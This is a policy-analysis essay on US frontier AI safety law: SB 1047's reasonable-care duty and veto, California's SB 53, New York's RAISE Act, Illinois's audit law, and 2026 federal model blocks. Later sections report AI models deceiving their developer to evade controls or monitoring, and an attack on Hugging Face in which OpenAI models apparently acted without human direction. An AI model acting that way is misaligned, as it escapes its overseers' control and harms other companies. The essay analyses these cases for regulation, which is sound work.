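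The Attorney General would have enforced the bill in court. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million if that compute cost $200 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer who missed the 72-hour deadline without causing such harm or threat would therefore have owed no civil penalty, even though that deadline was among the clearest duties in the bill. A judge could also have awarded damages or issued an injunction, and the bill did not require harm for an injunction.

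### How the duty became one of reasonable care

Early drafts required more than reasonable care. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes a version in which a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. If it could, it was exempt from many of the other duties but had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to adopt safeguards and test the model after training.

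A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22. A developer could not rule out dangerous abilities without testing the model and, as the coalition read the bill, could not train the model until it had ruled them out. The committee replied that the bill only required the developer to decide *whether* it could rule them out. If it couldn't, which the committee thought likely in most cases, it could still train the model under safeguards. The committee was right about the text, but the exemption still depended on a judgement about a model that did not yet exist.

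| Text | What the developer had to do or show | Which models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | 10^26 operations *or* equivalent performance |
| 5 June | Give "reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability to earn an exemption | 10^26 operations *and* $100 million |
| Committee amendments, 18 June | Write a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, with no exemption | The same, but a regulator may reset the compute figure from 2027 |
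| August | Take "reasonable care" | The same, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning |

In June, *SB 1047* (2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed abolishing the exemption, so that every developer above the threshold would have to assess its model. The proposal kept "reasonable assurance" as the test of a good protocol. Anthropic objected to the phrase in a July letter that offered support if legislators amended the bill. The company opposed "broad pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm occurred. It wanted the bill to hold companies responsible for "actual catastrophes" instead, according to a passage quoted in *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, a forum comment on the letter.

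The Assembly Appropriations Committee changed the standard to reasonable care in August. It also removed the perjury penalty, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk, and dropped the Frontier Model Division, a specialised regulator that earlier drafts would have created. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's close reading of the amended text, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with many of the committee's changes.

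"Assurance" describes how confident the developer can be in the result, whereas "care" describes what it did. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The best available tests would detect that ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, and they find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability anyway is

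(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

A developer that ran the best tests in existence can make a good case that it tested with reasonable care. It would have much more difficulty giving reasonable assurance when there is still a 1-in-46 chance that the model has the ability. The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" therefore helped developers most where the science of testing was weakest.

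But legislators softened only part of the bill. The ban on release still depended on the risk itself, so a court could accept that the developer had tested carefully and still find the remaining 2.2% unreasonable. The June amendments had strengthened this ban. Earlier drafts required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model. The Assembly committee worried that this arguably required them only to try not to, so it substituted a plain prohibition.

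### Two versions of the trigger

The version the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, it also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26-operation model from 2024. The bill measured performance by whatever benchmarks were "commonly used" for state-of-the-art models.

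This second test, a guard against under-inclusion, would have been hard to apply. The Senate committee asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used, and thought the definition lacked clarity. An even bigger difficulty was that a developer would have had to compare its model with one that nobody had built, since according to the Assembly committee the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations. Because the test named 2024, the required performance would also have stayed fixed as AI improved, so ordinary models would eventually have met it.

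By 5 June, amendments had removed the bill's performance test and added a $100 million cost floor. To see the effect, suppose the cost of 10^26 operations falls to $40 million and consider two hypothetical models. Cedar is a small model trained with excellent methods, and Rowan is a large one trained with poor methods.

| Model | Training compute | Cost | Performance | May version | Final version |
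|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 2 × 10^25 | $8 million | Equal to a 10^26-operation model from 2024 | Covered, by performance | Not covered |
| Rowan | 1.5 × 10^26 | $60 million | Mediocre | Covered, by compute | Not covered |

If Rowan is harmless as well as mediocre, the bill's final version helpfully saves its developer the cost of a protocol and yearly audits. Cedar's omission is more worrying because it has the abilities that led legislators to choose 10^26, yet its developer would have no duties under the bill.

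From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to update the compute figure every year, but only the legislature could change the cost floor. A model had to pass both tests, so the lowest amount of compute that the law could reach was the larger of

the agency's figure and $100 million ÷ the price of one operation.

If 10^26 operations cost $40 million, a model trained from scratch would need 2.5 × 10^26 to reach the $100 million threshold. The agency could then exempt more models by raising its compute threshold, but lowering it, even to 10^25, would not cover any more models trained from scratch. Mowshowitz foresaw this in 2024 and offered it as reassurance to smaller companies. The Assembly committee warned that the legislature might have to step in if cheap 10^26-operation models proved capable of critical harm.

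Fine-tuning raised another problem. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became responsible for the result, while the original developer was meant to be responsible for models fine-tuned with less. The Assembly committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. It cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4 and guidance from OpenAI suggesting that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many, can start to change a model's behaviour.

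The August amendments added a $10 million floor to the fine-tuning test, but apparently introduced a drafting error into a numerical rule that was supposed to be easy to apply. The original developer was responsible for "covered model derivatives", which included a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 is not a derivative, so neither the original developer nor the fine-tuner is responsible for it, even if the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards. Supporters plainly intended the opposite, since Mowshowitz's guide makes the original developer responsible for all cheaper modifications. A court might have agreed with them, because the bill directed courts to read it liberally in light of its purposes.

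### Could a developer know what the duty required?

Opponents argued that developers could not know in advance what would satisfy the bill. The trade group Chamber of Progress called the certification requirements "hopelessly unworkable". The Senate committee, though broadly sympathetic, conceded in April that the bill's language was "arguably overly vague" and that it used the word "reasonable" in a great many places. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports that later critics said the bill would base liability on best practices that did not yet exist. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the legislature for the added "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems.

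Supporters replied that tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which supporters wrote, claims that the bill "provides more clarity than existing tort law". Kohler and Klaus largely agree.

The final bill did give a court more to work with than it has in an ordinary negligence case. It listed four considerations:

- the quality of the developer's protocol;
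- how faithfully the developer followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models;
- the rigour of the developer's work in investigating and managing the risk.

The state would also have published yearly guidance with more specific components of the duties.

A developer could check fairly easily whether it had followed its own protocol, but the other considerations helped less. Asking whether the protocol was good does little to help a court decide whether the developer took reasonable care. The bill also did not say how much weight each consideration carried, the same weakness Diver found in a list of factors for retiring pilots. Comparing a developer with its rivals is more concrete, but there were few rivals, and if all of them wrote weak protocols, each would look normal. To guard against this, the bill made the considerations "relevant but not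 conclusive". A judge could therefore find a whole industry's practices inadequate, but no set of precautions guaranteed compliance. For the ban on release, the supporters' summary defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is unlikely to help an engineer decide whether to release a model.

Opponents of SB 1047 were right that developers could not know exactly what the duty of reasonable care required. But the veto did not remove that uncertainty. A developer whose model contributes to a disaster in California can still face a negligence claim, without the bill's list of considerations or any state guidance. The vagueness objection applies more strongly to what the bill added to negligence law.

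### What the Attorney General could do before any harm

California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. But someone must first be injured, and the victim must show that the developer owed her a duty. SB 1047 would have removed both conditions for the Attorney General. Kohler and Klaus acknowledge that the bill would have broadened the state's authority, since California could have sought an injunction against a company that refused to test an advanced model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill merely restated tort law.

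If a developer's published protocol contained no tests for biological misuse, although its main competitors all ran them, nobody would have a negligence claim until harm occurred. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could compare the protocols and ask a judge to order the tests. The developer would then know exactly what it had to do, and it would owe no civil penalty for having guessed wrong unless it had caused harm or an imminent threat. An injunction thus turns a standard into a rule for one company before that company owes a penalty for violating it. It also works against a judgment-proof developer, which can afford to run a test even if it may be unable to pay for a disaster.

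An unpredictable judge could still cost the developer a great deal. An order delaying a release by six months may cost far more than the $20 million penalty, and courts have little experience with the technology. Anthropic (2024) had a related concern in its August letter. The state's guidance was not binding, but its audit regulations were, and auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement, including reasonable care. The company's best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before harm. If auditors had treated the guidance as a checklist, though, the standard would have become more like a rule, giving developers better notice but less room to use methods the guidance hadn't anticipated.

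The Attorney General also may not often have acted in time. The bill did not require approval before release, and developers could submit the statement of compliance up to 30 days afterwards. The June amendments would have required a certificate from an accredited auditor before each release from 2028, but the final text required only a yearly audit. A late injunction can still work against a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The duty to be able to shut a model down did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. The Attorney General would have had some earlier warning from the published protocols and from employees, whom the bill protected if they reported dangers. But legislators had abolished the Frontier Model Division, whose staff would have been best placed to recognise a weak protocol.

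### What Newsom objected to

Governor Newsom's published reasons for the veto concern the bill's numerical trigger, which in effect he thought both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the key question as whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict requirements to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

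In his veto message, Newsom did not mention reasonable care or call the bill vague. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating these risks. He may have had other reasons that he did not publish, but none of those he gave was an objection to the bill's open-ended duty.

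His point about smaller models has held up well. According to Kaplan's figures for Anthropic, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But that is a reason to cover more models. The performance test that legislators dropped in June would have helped, though it measured general performance and might have missed a dangerous small model built for biology that did badly on general benchmarks.

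The objection about basic functions is weaker. A model used almost entirely to draft emails can still help one user with a weapon, so the risk depends on the model's capabilities as well as its usual use. Mowshowitz argues similarly in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that if developers may build unsafe systems, restrictions on their use will be impossible to enforce. But Newsom was right that some burdens were no lighter for less dangerous models. Reasonable care requires little of a developer whose model is harmless, but that developer would still have had to pay for the protocol and the yearly audit.

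A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 figure but dropped the duty of reasonable care. Wiener's office presented it in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* as a transparency law for safety plans.

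## California, New York and Illinois: laws that enforce a developer's own safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. Under SB 53, a court mainly has to decide whether the developer did what it said it would do, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

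The framework has to cover ten topics, including the abilities that would make a model a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, its use of outside testers, the protection of unreleased parameters against theft, and the risks from models it uses only internally. But the Act doesn't specify which abilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough, and it doesn't require a developer to withhold a model that fails its tests. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it put no such duty in the operative text.

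In Kaplow's terms a framework can work as a rule, because its content is settled before the conduct it governs. Unusually, the regulated company settles that content itself. American seafood processors have worked under a similar arrangement since the 1990s. Each writes a plan that identifies the hazards in its own plant and sets limits, such as a maximum storage temperature, that it must keep to. Federal inspectors can object if a plan leaves a hazard uncontrolled. California's Attorney General can sue over a framework that omits one of the ten topics, because the Act penalises failure to publish a "compliant document". However, the Attorney General has no clear ground for objecting to a framework that covers all ten but sets weak limits.

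The arrangement suits a technology that developers understand better than legislators do, and a developer can revise its framework far faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But developers duplicate one another's work. If eight developers each spend the $5 million a year assumed earlier for a framework, together they spend $40 million, four times the yearly cost of a $20 million rule that lawmakers rewrite every two years.

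### Could a court find a framework breached?

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises that a model with "High" capability will have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. Suppose the company releases such a model with a filter that stops 95% of dangerous requests in testing. A court could read this as a promise about results and decide for itself whether 95% was sufficient, which would bring back much of the reasonable-care inquiry that SB 53 left out. Or it could read it as a promise about procedure. Under the framework, an internal group reviews the safeguards and the company's leaders decide, so OpenAI would then break its promise only by skipping the review or ignoring its own conclusion.

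The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change. A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had acknowledged the change, but it would have more trouble deciding whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed about what OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving them out. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

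It is unclear who should benefit when a developer's framework is ambiguous. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which here would favour the state. But they also hesitate to penalise a defendant for breaking a command it could not have understood. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the Act liberally in light of its purposes, and a company would have a weak argument that it was confused by a sentence it wrote itself. No court has yet ruled on the point.

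A numerical promise would cause fewer problems. If a framework said that outside experts would test every new model for at least 30 days before release, a judge could check the dates.

### How New York lost its two standards

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted in the National Law Review, and prohibited them from releasing a model that would create such a risk. These standards closely resembled those in SB 1047, and a developer could have violated them even while fully following its own safety protocol.

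In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and the legislature then enacts them as amendments the following year. According to Lapowsky, in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to replace the bill's entire text with SB 53's, with minimal changes. The American Prospect points out that this turned a safety "protocol" into a "framework" describing the developer's general approach.

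City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators restored a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and obtained a new state office to oversee developers. They also changed two phrases borrowed from California's law. A California framework describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas a New York framework has to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. Courts usually assume that legislators who change the wording of a borrowed text intend a different meaning, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the two states' frameworks as identical. A company that wrote "we weigh all relevant evidence" under each heading might satisfy California's law but would have a harder time satisfying New York's.

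The text that Hochul signed in December 2025 still contained both of the original standards. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that her signature was conditional on the agreed amendments, which became law on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the signed article and replaced it with one that contains neither the duty to implement appropriate safeguards nor the ban on release. The signed act was due to take effect on its ninetieth day, about 19 March, so the ban may have been law for a week, though nobody seems to have tried to enforce it.

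Accounts of why Hochul did this rely heavily on opponents of the change. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) says that AI companies had urged the state to mirror SB 53, and the San Francisco Public Press describes a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in both states. Lapowsky adds that a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just launched an ad against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. One anonymous source's "gut reaction" was that this scared the governor. Hochul's office replied that donations did not influence her and that she judged bills on their merits.

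The lobbying happened, but a gut reaction is weak evidence of Hochul's motive. The threat of federal preemption could also explain her choice. President Trump had said that week that he would sign an order establishing "One Rulebook" for AI, and some people were already proposing SB 53 as the national standard. Whatever her reason, the result fits a pattern that CSIS found across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

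### What the numbers settle

The three state laws share most of their wording, including the compute and revenue tests discussed earlier. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the newest.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
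| The clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

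The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a developer's logs show on 3 March that it has probably lost control of a model and that somebody was hurt, and its investigators confirm this on 20 March. New York's deadline is 6 March. California's is 4 April, if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. Of the 29 days between them, 12 come from New York's shorter limit and 17 from the words "reasonable belief". Those words also make the deadline less certain, because a court has to decide when the logs were strong enough to support such a belief. A judge who knows the outcome may put that moment too early because of the hindsight bias that Korobkin describes.

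The reporting deadline applies only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define narrowly. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, which for property means more than $1 billion of damage. The remaining category requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". An engineer could need more than 72 hours to decide whether an incident meets that last condition.

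California excuses a false or misleading statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. New York and Illinois copied this defence. For example, it protects a company that tests its model competently and wrongly reports that the model can't help build a weapon. It doesn't cover late reports or broken commitments. If a company misses a step in its framework but honestly and reasonably announces that it followed the framework, the defence covers the announcement but not the missed step.

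The laws set exact maximum penalties but don't specify how to count violations. If a developer promises in its framework to review monitoring logs weekly and skips the reviews for a year, the state might allege one violation or 52. In New York the maximum penalty would be $1 million for one violation and $154 million for 52 ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other 51). A single $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it, and that penalty alone would give a developer no reason to run a promised test that cost $2 million. The act that Hochul signed had set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million.

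Smaller developers must still publish short transparency reports and report critical incidents on time, but the penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers.

New York and Illinois also have a registration rule that leaves almost nothing to judgement. From January 2027, to develop or operate a frontier model in either state, a large developer must file a statement of who owns it and whom officials can contact, and pay its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

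### Promising little, or changing the promise

A developer that writes its own rules has a reason to make them easy to meet. If one company promises 30 days of testing before every release, another promises "appropriate testing", and both test for 20 days, only the first has clearly broken its framework, even though the public is equally safe with either. Negligence suits already give lawyers a reason to recommend a vague framework, and penalties for breaking a framework give them another.

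SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. The Act doesn't require the justification to be a good one, and no official has to approve it. A company could shorten its tests on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the new framework on 30 June. The state could argue that the old framework still applied on 2 June, since the Act requires companies to comply with their published framework, but the text doesn't settle this.

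Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains instead that the Act has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed the bill, saying it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly calls the regime "foundational but limited".

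The best defence of SB 53 is that it was meant to produce the evidence later laws will need, rather than to guarantee safety. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on implementing the Act, says that lawmakers risk entrenching bad policies if they act early and risk serious harm if they wait. The Act leaves companies to design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and lets government bodies verify what they report. The report says that California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be, and that it must strengthen its capacity to assess models.

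This is a good answer to the complaint that frameworks contain weak promises, because officials who compare several frameworks will learn, even from weak promises, which safeguards developers think are feasible. Vague promises are a bigger problem for the Carnegie argument, since officials learn nothing from a framework that commits to nothing specific. New York is better equipped to address this because its new office may adopt regulations to implement the act. The office could specify what "in detail" means, for instance by requiring each developer to name its tests and the scores that would trigger safeguards. It probably couldn't set the scores itself, since the act only requires developers to describe their own.

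On verification, the text of SB 53 is closer to the critics' account than to Carnegie's. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but the Act does not let it inspect developers or demand test results. The Act relies mainly on whistleblowers to reveal hidden breaches. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for reporting concerns internally. New York's amended act has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers.

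### Outside auditors

Illinois tries to solve the verification problem with auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, who describe its audit requirement as unique among the three states. (New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act, as Cooley reports.)

From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to the unredacted framework and any other material it reasonably needs, although the developer can make it read sensitive documents on the premises and forbid it to take notes. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer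 then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. Skipping the audit carries the same penalties as breaking the framework.

An auditor could find that a company had promised 30 days of testing and done 20. It could report much less about a company that promised "appropriate testing", because the Act requires it to assess compliance with the framework, not the framework's quality. Auditors may still make vague promises more definite over time. An auditor has to decide what "appropriate" meant before signing a report, and if the few firms able to do this work interpret the word similarly, developers will learn what to expect before any court has ruled.

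Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary. On the same day Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

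An earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Those standards might have specified the level of safety that SB 53 leaves undefined, but the enacted text doesn't include the commission.

SB 813 could still affect negligence suits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under one of the identified standards is relevant but not conclusive, the same weight that SB 1047 would have given a developer's protocol. A good audit would help a developer persuade a jury. A California designation may also help auditors show that they are competent, as Illinois requires, because Illinois law doesn't specify who certifies them.

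### Enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, and the main duties in New York and Illinois had not yet begun. In February, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

The attack on Hugging Face that July gave the office its first large case. OpenAI said several of its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Subpoenas partly answer the complaint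 about verification, because an attorney general who already suspects something can compel a company to produce documents, but they don't help find breaches that nobody suspects.

The attack also shows how little SB 53's incident rule covers. An AI system broke into another company without a human directing it, which is close to what the legislature feared. But there were no reports of deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests $1 billion of damage. So OpenAI would have had to file a report within 15 days only if its models had deceived the company to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about each of those conditions. The duty to publish a transparency report wouldn't have applied to the unreleased model, because that duty begins when a developer makes a model available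 to others.

The framework is the more promising basis for a penalty because a developer can violate it without hurting anyone. It must describe how the company manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If OpenAI had promised a specific kind of isolation for its tests but not provided it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 provides for injunctions only in whistleblower cases, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek one over a developer's precautions. But SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, and California's unfair competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices.

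Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) connects the suit to the Hugging Face attack, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The public nuisance claim rests on a far older and vaguer standard than anything in SB 53. The state must generally prove an unreasonable interference with the public's rights, so a court may have to decide how much safety testing OpenAI owed the public, which SB 53 left to the company.

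## When the US government may block a model: the 2026 bills and the Commerce Department's interventions

None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. No federal AI statute allowed this in June 2026 either, but that month the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

### The June interventions

In early June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, before officials had finished the framework, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners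 using Fable 5. An online service has no quick way to learn every customer's nationality, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all customers until 1 July.

On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. The company said it did not think this process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In Lee's view, set out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), this answered the question, open since 12 June, of whether the government had singled out Anthropic or had a new policy for the whole industry.

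The framework arrived in early August, but the administration did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) also used the phrase "de facto" licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, and noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments. According to hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the benchmark that decides whether a model is covered is classified, so developers can find out if their model is covered only by approaching the government.

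Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop a licensing scheme without a statute behind it. That may be true of the executive order, which cites no authority for licensing. But the June block relied on export control law, which Congress enacted and which exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from public comment and the usual form of judicial review. A court would have even less to review in OpenAI's case, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. A passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* raises the question of who outside the laboratories would have standing to sue, and predicts that national security would make any such case difficult.

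### Why unpublished discretion is not a standard

The June decisions lacked three things that even a vague standard, such as "no unacceptable security risk", normally has. Under a duty of reasonable care, for example, the standard is public, so a developer at least knows what question a court will ask, a judge who finds a breach has to explain why, and the next developer can read the explanation. Kaplow describes a standard as getting its content after the conduct, but the content of the June decisions never became public. OpenAI therefore could not look up what had been wrong with Fable 5 on 12 June, or what had changed by 1 July, and adjust GPT-5.6 accordingly.

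Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes how the government has repeatedly intervened in individual companies without clear rules for doing so. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government was unprepared because it had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts it needed. Khan called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

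Calfee and Craswell's model shows why an undisclosed test is a problem for safety as well as fairness. Suppose an AI model earns its developer $20 million a day, so a 19-day block, the length of Fable 5's absence, would cost $380 million. The developer could spend $30 million on better safeguards. If officials apply a known test and the safeguards would cut the chance of a block from 20% to 10%, they would save the developer $38 million on average, which is more than they cost. If nobody outside the government knows the test, the developer may think the safeguards would cut the chance only to 19%. The expected saving would then be only $3.8 million, and the developer would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

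Secrecy also makes it impossible to confirm or rule out bad motives. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the government for months over military use of its models, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the shutdown was part of that dispute. A published test would let anyone ask whether a rival's model would have failed it too.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A benchmark for offensive hacking could show an adversary which weaknesses the government worries about, and a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to do well on them. These reasons don't explain why the administration can't publish the categories of danger, the level of evidence it requires or the procedure for appeal. The government may have shown the framework to the companies concerned, in which case it works for them as a secret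 rule.

### Anthropic's draft: exact numbers inside a prediction

Anthropic had more reason than anyone to want a published procedure. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of several listed causes. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department could not issue the order itself but would have to petition a federal court with a detailed case of its own. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model.

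The two figures settle some cases the way a bright-line rule would. A model that could help thieves take $300 million from a bank falls outside the test, however likely the theft is. But a judge can't count the victims of a future attack the way a police officer with a speed gun measures a passing car. The judge would have to predict the harm, applying the words "foreseeable" and "imminent".

The court might accept one expert's estimate that a model has a 2% chance per year of enabling an attack with more than 50 victims. Whether that risk is large would then depend on how long a period counts as imminent.

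| "Imminent" means within | Chance of such an attack |
|---|---|
| One month | 0.17%, or about 1 in 600 |
| One year | 2%, or 1 in 50 |
| Five years | 9.6%, or about 1 in 10 |

The risk is the same in every row, and the draft's numbers do not help a judge choose between the rows or decide how probable a harm must be before it is foreseeable. Existing law offers some support for reading "imminent" broadly. American courts have found an "imminent" danger under the hazardous-waste statute where contamination was already present, even though people might not fall ill for years. But a judge could as easily take the meaning from self-defence law, where an imminent attack is one that is about to begin. The government would then almost need to know of a plot before it could block a model.

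The court would also have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might do so anyway, because the government's case consists of that harm, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress left it out deliberately.

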